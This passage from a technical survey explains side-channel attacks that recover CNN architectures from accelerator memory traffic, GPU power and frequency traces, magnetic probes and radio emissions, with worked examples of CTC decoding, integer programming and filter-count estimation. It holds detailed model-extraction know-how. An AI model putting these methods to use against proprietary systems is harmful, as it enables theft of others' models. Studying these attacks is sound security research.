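Hansika Weerasena and Prabhat Mishra, in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, assume an attacker who can see traffic inside the accelerator as well as traffic to main memory. Their attack counts the reads and writes between the accelerator's internal buffer and its grid of arithmetic units in each clock cycle, for a short stretch of each layer.

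The chips they study save energy by reusing data. A unit may keep a weight until it no longer needs it, or pass an input to its neighbour so the neighbour doesn't have to fetch it. The number of new reads in each cycle then depends on the filter's shape.

In one example, a simulated chip with four rows of 12 units runs AlexNet's second layer. The chip reads each weight once, for a total of 614,400 reads, and the initial candidates for the layer's shape include 256 filters of width 5 and 64 filters of width 10. In the first cycle, the chip reads 40 weights and 10 inputs. The four rows share their inputs, so each row must be using 10 units. The chip loads only complete rows of a filter, so a filter narrower than 10 must have a width that divides 10, which rules out widths 4 and 8.

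In the second cycle each row of units needs only two fresh inputs, because its neighbours pass on the rest. Two rows of a width-5 filter fit into 12 units, so each filter row would take one fresh input and the stride would be 1. Only one row of a width-10 filter fits, so its stride would be 2. The pattern of reads shows that the output is 27 wide before pooling. To produce that width, the width-10 filter would need a padding of 17.5, while the width-5 filter needs a padding of 2.

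The output width of 27 is the most valuable part of this, because pooling hides it from an observer of main memory. Dividing the layer's 186,624 outputs before pooling by 27 × 27 gives the number of filters, 256. The attacker needs this cycle-by-cycle detail for only 27 of the layer's 11.2 million cycles.

Weerasena and Mishra applied the method to LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, an object detector, on six simulated chips of two designs. The method left one possible structure in every case, while the 2018 attack left six for LeNet and 24 for AlexNet. The researchers got the same result when they built two of the chips on an FPGA.

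However, the method finds single answers partly because of its search rules. For AlexNet's first layer, which has the same settings as the padding example in the first section, it tries every padding from 0 to 10 and rejects a padding of 1 because the output would be 55.5 wide. Software normally rounds this down to 55, which makes the counts for paddings of 0 and 1 identical, so an attacker who allows for rounding is left with two structures. The 2018 attack listed this layer with a padding of 1 or 2, and Weerasena and Mishra give it as 0.

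Pooling has a similar problem. The search starts from the smallest window and returns the first one that fits, so it can't report that several windows fit. AlexNet's first pooling layer reduces a feature map from 55 wide to 27 with a window of 3 and a stride of 2. With rounding down, a window of 2 and the same stride also gives 27, so the search would return the wrong window.

The attacker also needs access to the inside of the chip. Weerasena and Mishra suggest gaining it through a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture, microscopic probes, or compromised firmware. In their FPGA test, they built the counting circuits into the accelerator themselves. The attacker must also know the chip's layout and how it assigns work to its units, which is plausible for open designs but much harder for proprietary ones. The 2018 attack needed only the traffic to main memory, but it left more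 candidates.

### Where the counts blur

Every method so far assumes that the layer's shape fixes the amount of work. This assumption can fail when a library computes convolutions with another algorithm, such as Winograd's, which replaces many of the multiplications with additions. Yan and colleagues say in their 2018 preprint that these algorithms are vulnerable to similar cache attacks, but they don't develop one. Measurement error is a separate problem. The whole-number rules can tolerate a little of it, and researchers have also applied them to the noisy predictions of trained recognisers. But once the error is large enough for a neighbouring whole number to fit, the equations give several answers or a wrong one.

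Zeros are harder to deal with. ReLU produces many of them, and designers often remove weights that contribute little, so much of a layer's data may be zeros. Some accelerators compress or skip zeros to save time, so the volume of traffic depends on how many numbers are non-zero, which changes with the input image. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, the attacker sees the true size multiplied by an unknown factor, which averaging over many runs doesn't reveal. Weerasena and Mishra say their method can't be applied directly to networks with such sparse layers.

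The HuffDuff attack, described in *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023), partly gets round this. The attacker sends in images that are zero everywhere except at one pixel and counts the non-zero outputs. When the pixel is in the middle of the image, a one-dimensional filter of width 5 covers it in five placements, giving five non-zero outputs. When the pixel is at the very edge, only three placements cover it, then four at the next position and five from there on. A filter of width 3 gives two and then three. The position at which the count stops rising therefore gives the filter width, even though the total volume of traffic no longer does.

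HuffDuff mainly recovers filter widths, and missing weights in the filter distort the pattern. In a five-layer network that Shrivastava and Sarangi tested, the edge effect was clearest in the first layer and weakened in deeper layers.

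## Reading the layer sequence with trained sequence models

The counts used in the equations are less exact on graphics processors (GPUs), because caches absorb part of each layer's memory traffic and the software may split a layer into several operations. Hu and colleagues counted seven ways of computing a convolution in Nvidia's library, some with more than ten operations, and between 65 and 1,500 operations in a whole network. An attacker who can't tell which operations belong to the same layer can't write equations for that layer.

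The order of the layers is more regular than the counts, because designers tend to repeat a few patterns, such as a convolution, then batch normalisation, then ReLU, with an occasional pooling layer. Speech is regular in a similar way, so the surrounding sounds and the habits of the language usually settle a word even when one sound is unclear. Hu and colleagues therefore used speech recognition tools in *DeepSniffer*. They trained a recogniser on traces of networks that they had generated themselves. It outputs the list of layer types. The published search-space counts were calculated as if the attacker already had this list.

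### Five hints per operation

For each operation that the GPU runs, the recogniser in *DeepSniffer* receives five numbers:

- how long the operation took
- how much data it read from memory
- how much it wrote
- the ratio of its input to its output, taking the input to be whatever the previous operation wrote
- its dependency distance, which is how many operations back the attacker must go to find the oldest result that it reads

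Only the dependency distance requires memory addresses. It is short throughout a plain chain of layers but jumps at an Add layer that ends a skip connection, because that layer reads the output of a much earlier operation.

These hints are not enough to identify an operation in isolation, because batch normalisation, ReLU and some of the operations inside a convolution look much alike. When Hu and colleagues classified each operation separately, they got about 30% wrong, and over 50% for the most complex networks.

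A recurrent network did much better. It processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier items, so its classification of each operation depends on the ones before it. For each operation, it outputs a probability for each of seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, add and concatenation.

### Connectionist temporal classification

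The recurrent network produces one set of probabilities per operation, but the attacker wants one label per layer, and the layer boundaries are unmarked. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this mismatch by adding a blank label, which means that an operation adds no new layer.

A path is a choice of one label for every time step. To turn a path into a layer sequence, CTC merges identical neighbouring labels and then deletes the blanks. The paths "convolution, convolution, ReLU" and "blank, convolution, ReLU" both become "convolution, ReLU". The blank also lets a path represent the same layer twice in a row. For example, "convolution, blank, convolution" gives two convolutions, while three convolution labels in a row give only one.

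For a small example, take three operations and only two layer types, and suppose the recurrent network gives these probabilities:

| | Operation 1 | Operation 2 | Operation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution (C) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ReLU (R) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Blank (–) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The probability of a path is the product of its three entries. Five paths collapse to the sequence convolution, ReLU:

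CCR: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.180
C–R: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144
–CR: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.090
CRR: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036
CR–: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.018

The paths for "convolution, ReLU" total 0.468. The next most likely sequence is a single convolution, whose six paths total 0.264, so the decoder returns "convolution, ReLU". This example has only 27 paths to check, but a real trace has far too many, so the decoder uses beam search, which extends only the most promising partial sequences.

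Training uses the same sum. The loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gives to the true sequence, here −ln 0.468 = 0.76, and training adjusts the recurrent network to lower it. The attacker needs to know only which layers each training network has and in what order, and already knows this for networks they generated.

The decoder multiplies the probabilities of the steps together as if they were independent, so it does not account for which layers tend to follow which. Only the recurrent network can capture those patterns.

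### Error rates, and what happens without some of the hints

Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, using 80% for training and the rest for validation. The generator joins three kinds of block (convolution and ReLU; fully connected and ReLU; convolution, ReLU and pooling), with or without batch normalisation, and sometimes adds skip connections or parallel branches. They tested on standard designs. The error is the edit-distance error from the first section.

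| Network | Error | Memory addresses used |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.020 | no |
| VGG-19 | 0.017 | no |
| ResNet34 | 0.040 | yes |
| ResNet101 | 0.067 | yes |
| ResNet152 | 0.068 | yes |
| NASNet (large) | 0.144 | yes |

Depth alone raises the error relatively little, since ResNet152 is more than four times as deep as ResNet34 but its error is less than twice as high. Branching seems to matter more. The preprint also reports an error of 0.117 for Inception, which has many parallel branches, and NASNet, which was found by automated search, has even more complex connections.

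The preprint shows the predicted sequence for ResNet34 next to the true one. The two sequences differ in two places out of 124 layers, an error of 0.016. The reported error of 0.040 would mean five mistakes, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Losing the memory addresses costs surprisingly little. On random networks the error stayed at 0.06 for plain chains, and rose from 0.06 to 0.07 for networks with skip connections and from 0.10 to 0.12 for those with parallel branches as well. Random noise of up to 30% on the hints doubled the average error, from 0.08 to 0.16. (All of these hints came from a profiling tool, so even the noise was artificial.)

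Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, rebuilt the attack to defend against it, and tested it with more of the hints missing. They generated 6,000 random networks for small images and 6,000 for large ones, ran them on two newer GPUs, and trained recognisers of five sizes on each set of hints.

| Hints available | Error, small images | Error, large images |
|---|---|---|
| Running time only | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 |
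| Running time and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 |
| Both, plus cache statistics | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 |

The near-perfect bottom row comes from an easier task than the one in *DeepSniffer*. Li and colleagues labelled only convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling and the final softmax, because their compiler merges batch normalisation and ReLU into the layer before. The readings were also exact, and the validation networks came from the same generator as the training networks. Testing on random networks can evidently overstate a recogniser's accuracy. The recognisers without cache statistics did poorly on the large-image versions of VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, even though the ones that used memory traffic had made only three or four mistakes per hundred layers on random networks.

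*DeepSniffer* is weaker on each layer's settings. Hu and colleagues estimate the size of the feature maps from how much data each ReLU reads, because over 98% of those reads miss the cache and so reach the memory bus. Most of the estimates are within a few per cent of the true size. For the other settings, they assume a stride of 1 and pick at random among the filter sizes and paddings that satisfy the output formula. All four versions of ResNet-18 extracted this way had the wrong dimensions. Adversarial examples made with these substitutes still achieved the 75.9% success rate, so that kind of attack doesn't need exact settings.

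### Labelling every moment of a magnetic signal

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, also tried to recover the layers' settings. They used a $3 sensor to record the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, an attack that Gao and colleagues later compared with their own. The GPU finishes one operation before it starts the next, and the signal drops sharply between operations. The drops are clear only if the network processes many images at once, typically 64 to 96 for networks that take large photographs, so a device that handles one image at a time gives a much poorer signal.

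Maia and colleagues train a recogniser to label every reading, rather than using CTC, and treat a run of identical labels as one operation. Their recurrent network processes a window of 128 readings in both directions, so it can use the readings before and after each one. The drawback is that training requires a correct label for every reading. They got these labels by running 500 networks on their own GPU with software that logs when each operation starts and stops. Some of the networks were random and others were variants of VGG and ResNet.

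A few handwritten rules then clean up the result, for example by deleting a pooling layer that appears before an activation function, or an activation that lasts longer than the convolution before it.

The recogniser labelled 96.8% of readings correctly, but three quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which are easy to recognise. The F1 score was 0.994 for convolutions, 0.911 for ReLU, 0.588 for sigmoid and 0.499 for average pooling. Most of the mistakes were on short operations, which last for only a few readings at this sampling rate.

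The method recovered 40 of the 64 test networks exactly. The average edit-distance error over all 64 was 0.118, but all of that error came from the other 24, which must have averaged about 0.31, or roughly three mistakes for every ten operations.

### Choosing settings that fit together

To estimate a layer's settings, Maia and colleagues trained a separate small network for each combination of layer type and setting. Each network's input is the length of the layer's segment of the trace, the average signal in successive slices of that segment, and the same information for the next operation. They include the next operation because a ReLU or batch normalisation does more work when the convolution's output is larger.

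The estimated settings for 1,804 convolutional layers were 96% to 97% accurate. But a network with 50 convolutions has about 250 such settings, so several estimates are likely to be wrong, and the wrong ones will often contradict their neighbours. The shape equations can reveal these contradictions even when the trace gives no exact counts.

Maia and colleagues use integer programming to find the whole-number settings that minimise the sum of squared differences from the estimates, subject to constraints that ensure the network is valid.

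Suppose the input image is 32 wide and the network has two convolutions. The small networks return these estimates:

| | Input width a | Output width b | Filter width k | Padding p | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 30.6 | 16.3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Rounding each number separately makes layer 1's output 33 wide and layer 2's input 31 wide, although they are the same feature map. The program is to minimise

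(a1 − 31.2)² + (b1 − 33.1)² + (k1 − 3)² + (p1 − 1)² + (a2 − 30.6)² + (b2 − 16.3)² + (k2 − 5)² + (p2 − 1)²

over whole numbers that are zero or more, subject to

a1 = 32
a2 = b1
b1 = a1 + 2·p1 − k1 + 1
b2 = floor((a2 + 2·p2 − k2) / 2) + 1
b1 ≤ a1 and b2 ≤ a2
k1 and k2 are odd

The strides are constants here because treating them as variables would make the output formula divide one unknown by another, and the program would be much harder to solve. Maia and colleagues also fix dilation, the spacing between the positions that a filter covers, at its estimate, which is nearly always 1.

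With an odd filter and a stride of 1, layer 1's output can differ from 32 only by an even number. A width of 32 costs 1.21 + 1.96 = 3.17 and leaves the filter and padding as estimated. A width of 30 would cost nearly 11. So b1 and a2 are both 32. That leaves three plausible choices for layer 2:

| Filter width | Padding | Output width | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 |
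| 3 | 1 | 16 | 0.09 + 4 = 4.09 |

The program uses the output width to correct the padding estimate, and picks a filter width of 5 with a padding of 2. Standard software can solve such programs with more than 1,000 settings.

The solution is always a valid network but not always the right one. If the estimate of layer 2's output width had been 15.4 instead of 16.3, the program would have kept the padding of 1 and an output width of 15, which is also valid. The objective also measures the error in every setting in raw units. A 3% error on a width of 224 is nearly 7, which adds about 45 to the objective when squared, while changing a filter from 3 to 5 wide adds only 4. For large images, a modest error in a width can therefore outweigh a correct estimate of the filter.

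The constraints also rule out some real networks. Even-width filters are uncommon but do exist, and the part of an image-generating network that enlarges its feature maps breaks the rule that outputs can't exceed inputs. Maia and colleagues say such networks would need different constraints, and leave this to future work.

### How similar the reconstructions are

Maia and colleagues also trained the reconstructed networks and compared them with the originals. On small colour photographs, six of the seven reconstructions from one GPU scored within a percentage point of their targets. The reconstruction of AlexNet scored 85.26%, while AlexNet itself scored 81.68%. A gap that large suggests that the reconstruction was a different network.

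In one experiment relating edit distance to accuracy, AlexNet's accuracy fell as the number of random edits grew from one to five (0.05 to 0.28 when divided by the network's length).

The last measure was how often adversarial images built to fool a reconstruction also fooled the original network. For ResNet-18, they did so 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 97.7% for images built on a retrained copy of the true design and 97.2% for images built on ResNet-34. Here, the test barely distinguishes a network from one with almost twice as many layers. It is more informative for AlexNet, where images built on reconstructions succeeded 57% to 68% of the time, those built on a retrained copy 63%, and those built on other designs at most 40%.

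### Later recognisers

Research since then has extended the approach to new chips and more realistic measurements, without clearly improving its accuracy. In *MERCURY* (2023), Xiaobei Yan, Lou and colleagues attacked an Nvidia accelerator design running on an FPGA. The attacker rents part of the same FPGA and uses a circuit there to detect small changes in the shared supply voltage, so the attack needs no physical access or profiling tool. It needs only one trace of the target. The accelerator receives the settings for the next layer while it computes the current one, so the trace doesn't divide neatly into layers.

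The recogniser also returns some of the settings directly, because each type of convolution has its own label. There are only 12 types, with filters 2 to 5 wide and 10, 20 or 30 filters per layer. Giving each combination its own label would quickly become impractical on a realistic grid of settings.

Xiaobei Yan and colleagues compared a recurrent network with CTC to a transformer, which writes out the sequence one layer at a time and can use the whole trace at each step. On test traces from networks that read handwritten digits, the recurrent network's error was 0.02 and the transformer's was 0.15. For networks that classify colour photographs, the errors were 0.16 and 0.15. The researchers claim an error below 1% in the abstract, but the lowest error they report is 0.01, on the training traces.

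Even the 0.02 may overstate how well the recogniser works. The thousands of traces came from only 160 random networks, with 2 to 16 layers each. The paper does not report keeping any network out of the training set, so the recogniser may have been tested on new runs of networks it was trained on.

The transformer gave the most weight to the early part of the trace. Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the leakage occurs when the processor sends or stores the layer settings, before the accelerator does the computation. If so, protecting that short period might be an effective defence, though they haven't tested this.

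Gao and colleagues tested the magnetic-probe method and found that labelling every reading still worked poorly on slow signals. They therefore designed a recogniser to cut the trace into layers of very unequal length.

### What the learned order adds, and when it misleads

The main evidence that layer order helps comes from a comparison by Hu and colleagues. When they classified each operation separately, the error rose from 0.18 for plain chains to 0.5 for the most complex networks, while with the recurrent network it rose only from 0.065 to 0.104.

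Knowing how designers order layers explains only part of that gain. The recurrent network also receives the timing and traffic of earlier operations, which would help even if the layers were in random order. For example, it could recognise a convolution from the group of operations that make it up. *MERCURY* supports this, since its recogniser learned to identify layers from training networks whose layers were in random order. Xiaobei Yan and colleagues expected their recurrent network to do better on real designs, where it could exploit the order, but they didn't test this.

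A recogniser also learns layer order from the attacker's network generator, which may not build networks the way designers do. In Hu and colleagues' generator, every basic block with a convolution also has a ReLU after the convolution. In ResNet34, the last convolution of each block feeds the Add layer with no ReLU in between. Both mistakes in the printed ResNet34 sequence are an extra ReLU just before an Add, and the predicted ResNet18 has the same mistake in its last block. These mistakes are consistent with the recogniser having learned the generator's pattern, although it got the other 14 blocks of ResNet34 right.

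Suppose that nine in ten convolutions in the training set come before a batch normalisation and the rest before a ReLU, and that the evidence from the next operation is twice as likely under ReLU as under batch normalisation. The odds are then 9 to 2 in favour of batch normalisation, or 82%. Choosing batch normalisation is reasonable for most networks, but in a network that has none, this choice can be wrong after every convolution. Measuring the trace again won't help, because the error comes from the training set, not from noise. Clearer operations elsewhere in the trace may correct it, since the recurrent network can use them to detect that this network has no batch normalisation.

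Sequence models are therefore most likely to misread unusual designs, such as networks that put two convolutions in a row or apply ReLU before the convolution. Hu and colleagues argue that the basic patterns persist even in designs found by automated search. NASNet, one such design, had the highest error of any network they tested, but it also has the most complicated branches, so the result doesn't show whether the order of its layers or the connections between them caused the error.

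A correctly read layer sequence can still give the wrong architecture. Maia and colleagues added convolution, normalisation and pooling layers to a network and discarded these layers' outputs. The recogniser labelled the added operations correctly, but the reconstruction failed because the magnetic signal does not show which outputs the network later uses.

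## Cutting the trace into layers, then estimating each layer's settings

Most of the search remains even after the layer sequence is correctly recovered. On the Edge TPU grid, a 16-layer network takes about 199 bits to specify, of which only 48 specify the layer types and the rest specify their settings. A realistic grid has too many combinations of settings for each to have its own label, as in *MERCURY*.

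Several groups therefore first cut the trace into layers, then use a separate small model to estimate each setting of each layer. If a convolution can have 4 filter widths, 2 strides and 8 filter counts, a single classifier would have to tell 64 kinds of convolution apart, while three separate classifiers would have 4, 2 and 8 options.

### Layers that anyone can pick out by eye

On very simple hardware, a trace can be cut into layers without a trained model. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on networks made only of fully connected layers, running on two microcontrollers, the small processors found in appliances and sensors. A microcontroller carries out its operations one after another, so each node leaves its own mark on the trace, and the attackers could work out the number of nodes and layers by looking at it.

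Batina and colleagues identified activation functions by timing. Sigmoid, tanh and softmax need exponentials and divisions, and the code for these often takes different branches for different inputs, so each function has its own pattern of running times. They then worked through the network layer by layer, using what they recovered about one layer, including its weights, to attack the next. The attack needs some known inputs and outputs but no training data.

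Inspection of this kind depends on the processor doing one thing at a time. An accelerator computes many nodes at once, so they don't leave separate marks in the trace, and it often starts one step before finishing the last. A server processor can do hundreds of millions of multiplications in a millisecond, so if the attacker gets only one reading per millisecond, as Gao and colleagues did, a small layer can start and finish between two readings.

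### Counting batches on an accelerator

In *AI Attacks AI* (2025), Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay ran the smallest version of NVDLA, the open Nvidia accelerator design that *MERCURY* also targeted, on an FPGA and measured the chip's power draw directly. The accelerator multiplies, adds up results and moves data to and from memory at the same time. It also shares the board with a processor running Linux, whose background tasks cause additional power peaks.

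A layer could take only microseconds of a run that lasted more than a second, and their oscilloscope couldn't store the whole run in enough detail to show it. They first made a coarse recording of LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits. The recording showed three tall peaks, which they attribute to the convolutions and fully connected layers. They then repeated the run many times and recorded a different stretch in fine detail each time, which also showed the pooling layers.

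Gupta and colleagues trained eight classifiers, but none of them cuts the trace into layers. The attacker does that by finding peaks in the trace, although the paper suggests that a trained model could do it too. Counting peaks can give the wrong number of layers. Common versions of LeNet have at least four convolutional and fully connected layers, so at least one probably left no clear peak.

A layer's settings show up in the fine detail of the trace because of how the chip schedules its work. Gupta and colleagues explain in an earlier preprint that the chip holds a few weights in place while a strip of the input passes them, then moves on to the next few. A wider filter needs more of these passes, which makes each peak wider. More padding adds peaks without widening them, and a longer stride removes some peaks.

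This version of NVDLA runs up to eight filters at a time, so a layer with 20 filters runs in batches of 8, 8 and 4, and the same pattern appears three times in the trace. Counting three batches narrows the number of filters to between 17 and 24. Power draw rises with the number of filters running, so the height of the last batch's signal shows that it contains four. Similarly, a fully connected layer with 500 nodes produced 62 long peaks and a shorter one for the remaining four nodes. The method can recover any number, including those that are not powers of two.

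On 100 traces of LeNet, the classifiers were right 95% to 100% of the time. They were least accurate at telling maximum from average pooling, which look the same to the eye in a trace. Gupta and colleagues did not try to recover the padding of pooling layers, the weights or the inputs. They also did not need to identify activation functions, because the software for this version of the chip supports only ReLU.

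These scores come from an easy test. Each classifier learned from traces of a handful of networks, such as three for filter width, one for each width. The LeNet traces covered only the first convolution and the first pooling layer, and the first convolution receives the same kind of 28 × 28 image as the training networks. LeNet's second convolution receives a smaller feature map with more channels, which changes its running time just as a different filter width would. Gupta and colleagues expect the same classifiers to work on widely varying networks, but they haven't shown this for any layer deeper than the first two.

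### A label for every millisecond

Gao and colleagues had a much poorer signal and much larger networks, with up to 152 layers, so they trained a model to cut the traces into layers as well. Their traces have two channels, because the processor's energy meter reports the cores and the main memory separately.

The model is based on U-Net, a design that researchers developed to outline structures in medical images. It processes the trace in three stages:

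1. Four blocks each halve the length of the trace, which leaves a summary 16 times shorter that describes its overall shape.
2. A recurrent network processes this summary in both directions, so that each point reflects what came before and after it.
3. Four more blocks restore the original length. Direct links from the first four blocks bring back the fine detail that the shortening removed.

The output is a probability for each layer type at each reading. A run of readings with the same most likely type becomes one segment. This assumes that two layers of the same type never follow each other directly, which Gao and colleagues take to be true of neural networks in general. But some networks have two convolutions in a row, and this method merges them into one segment. Connectionist temporal classification avoids this problem with its blank label.

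Training needed a special rule for short layers. The usual loss adds up the error at every reading, so long layers dominate it. Suppose that a trace has 998 readings from a convolution and 2 from a fully connected layer, and that the model gives the right type a probability of 0.99 at each convolution reading but only 0.1 at the other two. The loss is

998 × (−ln 0.99) + 2 × (−ln 0.1) = 10.0 + 4.6 = 14.6

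so the layer that the model gets badly wrong accounts for less than a third of the total. Gao and colleagues add a second loss, which averages the probabilities within each layer first and then counts every layer once:

−ln 0.99 − ln 0.1 = 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31

Now the fully connected layer accounts for almost all of it. The calculation requires each layer's start and end times, which the attacker can log when running the training networks.

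They tested what each part contributes by removing it and training on 500 architectures:

| Version of the model | Readings labelled correctly | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.01% | 96.23% |
| Without the second loss | 98.03% | 83.58% |
| Without the recurrent network | 98.32% | 78.19% |
| U-Net alone | 96.57% | 58.16% |

Removing parts barely changes the share of readings that the model labels correctly, but the layer sequence gets much worse.

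### How well the cutting works

For the main test, Gao and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures, each run with five image sizes, and tested it on 5,760 traces from 1,152 other architectures. The model labelled 99.26% of the readings correctly, and its sequence accuracy was 99.75%, or about one mistake per 400 layers. It recovered the exact sequence for almost all the test traces. Short layers were again the hardest to label, with 92.93% of readings correct for average pooling and 94.43% for fully connected layers.

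These results are excellent for a signal this slow, but two features of the test help explain them. Gao and colleagues made about half the architectures by adding layers to VGG and ResNet or removing them, and the rest were random combinations. The test networks came from the same process as the training ones, so most resembled networks in the training set. The model also needs layers that take a long time to run. The attack needs only one query, but each query in these experiments contained 64 to 256 images, which stretched the average segment to about 1,000 readings, or one second. A service that handles one image at a time would leave far fewer readings per layer.

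With a web server running in the background, in a third container on the same machine, sequence accuracy on a set of random networks fell from 98.13% to 94.77%. Measuring each network three times and taking a majority vote raised it to 96.91%. Gao and colleagues don't say whether the web server was handling any requests.

Gao and colleagues also tested the processor's clock speed, which changes with power draw and which any program can read on an ordinary Linux machine. They spent two weeks recording frequency traces for the same 11,152 architectures and trained the model again from scratch. It labelled 99.20% of readings correctly, with a sequence accuracy of 99.04%. The method therefore works on both signals, but a model trained on power readings has not been shown to work on frequency readings. They give no scores for estimating individual layers' settings from frequency traces.

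### Estimating a filter count from the amount of work

Each segment then goes to separate models for the settings. These reuse the first half of the cutting model, with a final layer that gives one answer. For five of the seven settings, the model only has to choose from a short list:

| Setting | Options | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution: filter width | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 99.92% |
| Convolution: stride | 1, 2 | 99.82% |
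| Pooling: window size | 2, 3 | 100% |
| Pooling: stride | 1, 2 | 100% |
| Pooling: padding | 0, 1 | 100% |

The other two settings, the number of filters in a convolution and the number of nodes in a fully connected layer, can take a wide range of values. A classifier would need training traces for every value. Predicting the number directly is also difficult because the same number of filters can produce very different traces. A layer with 64 filters needs four times as much computation for a 56 × 56 output as for a 28 × 28 one, and twice as much with 128 input channels as with 64.

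This is the difficulty that Kurian and colleagues demonstrated with their two pooling layers, whose traces differed only because of the layer before. Gao and colleagues get around it by predicting the amount of work instead. In the notation of the earlier equations, with B images in a query, a convolution takes

work = F × F × D × K × V × V × B

multiplications. The attacker knows B, and the model for filter width gives F. The layer before gives D, the number of input channels, and the output formula gives V, the output width. Only K, the number of filters, is unknown, so dividing the predicted work by everything else gives it. The method then rounds the result to the nearest power of two. For a fully connected layer, the work is the number of inputs times the number of nodes times B, and the same division gives the number of nodes.

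The predictions for earlier layers are therefore used only in the division, after the learned model has run. The model predicts one quantity from one segment, so its training data doesn't need to include every combination of earlier layers.

The gain over predicting the filter count directly is largest when training data is scarce:

| Training traces | F1, filter count predicted directly | F1, filter count from predicted work |
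|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 93.28% | 98.93% |
| 2,500 | 72.54% | 97.09% |

Over all seven settings, the average F1, weighted by how often each one occurs, was 99.60%.

It is unclear what the work model bases its prediction on. A layer's duration is the clearest sign of how much work it does, but Gao and colleagues stretch or compress every segment to 1,024 readings before this step, which hides its original length. The model may be able to estimate that length from the segment's smoothness, because a segment stretched from ten readings looks much smoother than one compressed from several thousand.

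Because of the rounding to a power of two, the predicted work can be about 29% too low or 41% too high before the answer changes. But the method also assumes that the target's settings are among its options, and some of AlexNet's are not. AlexNet's third convolution has 384 filters, which even a perfect estimate of its work would round to 512, and its first convolution has filters 11 wide, which is not an option. If filter counts run from 16 to 2,048, the method considers 64 settings for a convolution (6 bits), compared with 352 for Yan and colleagues.

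### How one misplaced reading spreads

An error in cutting the trace can cause errors in one layer's estimated settings, which can then carry over to other layers. The example below uses invented numbers. It estimates a layer's work from the length of its segment, which is simpler than what Gao and colleagues do, but it uses the same division.

Suppose the processor does 100 million multiplications between readings, a query contains 64 images, and every feature map is 28 × 28. Three of the network's convolutions, with a ReLU after each, are:

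| Layer | Filter width | Input channels | Filters | Multiplications | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 0.2 billion | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 64 | 128 | 3.7 billion | 37 |
| 3 | 3 | 128 | 128 | 7.4 billion | 74 |

Now suppose the model gives layer 1 one reading that belongs to the ReLU after it. The segment is 3 readings long, which suggests 300 million multiplications:

300 million / (1 × 1 × 64 × 28 × 28 × 64) ≈ 93

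The nearest power of two on the method's logarithmic scale is 128. With the correct 2 readings, the result would have been about 62, which rounds to the true value of 64.

The boundaries of layer 2 are right, but the attacker now believes it has 128 input channels:

3.7 billion / (3 × 3 × 128 × 28 × 28 × 64) ≈ 64

Layer 2 really has 128 filters, but the estimate is 64, so layer 3 appears to have 64 input channels and its filter count comes out as 256 instead of 128. In a plain chain of layers, the estimates keep alternating between twice and half the true value, because the amount of computation in a layer determines only the product of its input channels and its filters. One misplaced reading has made all three filter counts wrong, although the model labelled more than 99% of the readings correctly.

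The same error in a longer layer would not have changed the estimate. Any segment from 27 to 52 readings long gives layer 2 the right filter count, as long as the layer's number of input channels is correct. These errors matter most in short layers, which the cutting model also labels least accurately.

An attacker can detect errors of this kind. If the network ends by averaging each channel and passing the results to a fully connected layer with ten outputs, the wrong channel count of 256 would make that layer appear to have five outputs, even though the attacker can see that the network returns ten scores. A search for settings that fit together, like the integer program of Maia and colleagues, could use this mismatch to find the mistake, but Gao and colleagues don't include such a step.

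They also don't say whether they calculated the filter-count test scores with the true or predicted settings of the earlier layers. If they used the true settings, the 98.93% leaves out errors that spread from layer to layer.

### Reading a GPU from across a room

The attacks described so far need a probe on the device or a program on the same machine. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses radio waves from a graphics processor, picked up by an antenna and receiver small enough to hide in a backpack.

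Parts of a graphics card, such as its memory clock and voltage regulators, give off radio waves all the time. When the processor reads or writes memory, the strength of these waves changes. The network's memory traffic therefore modulates the signal in much the same way as sound modulates an AM radio broadcast:

received signal = steady carrier × memory activity

Xiao and colleagues remove the carrier and much of the noise, which leaves a curve that steps up and down as one layer follows another. They reduce it to 10,000 readings per second, ten times the energy meter's rate.

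The model then follows a plan similar to Gao and colleagues'. It shortens the signal by a factor of 20 and processes the result with a transformer, which can relate any part of the signal to any other. It then restores the original length. The output is a set of numbers for each reading that describes the reading and its context, and a simple classifier uses these numbers to assign the reading a layer type.

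In the second step, 11 small estimators use the same numbers to predict the settings at every reading, so there is no need to cut out each segment and pass it to another model. The most common prediction for each setting within a layer becomes the estimate, so a few readings on the wrong side of a boundary don't change it unless the layer is very short. The estimates also don't depend on arithmetic from earlier layers, so a mistake in one layer doesn't pass to the next. However, the method has to estimate wide-ranging numbers directly, which worked worse in the power experiments.

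Kurian and colleagues argue that collecting enough training traces in advance is infeasible, and Xiao and colleagues try to reduce the work involved. Radio signals are slow to collect and label because the receiver is not synchronised with the graphics processor. Memory traffic has a similar overall shape, and a profiling tool on the attacker's own machine records it with the layer labels already attached. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained the model on memory traces from 2,300 architectures, then adjusted it with radio signals from 260. Using the memory traces raised the average share of correctly labelled readings from 92.5% to 97.6%, and the accuracy on settings from 86.2% to 94.2%.

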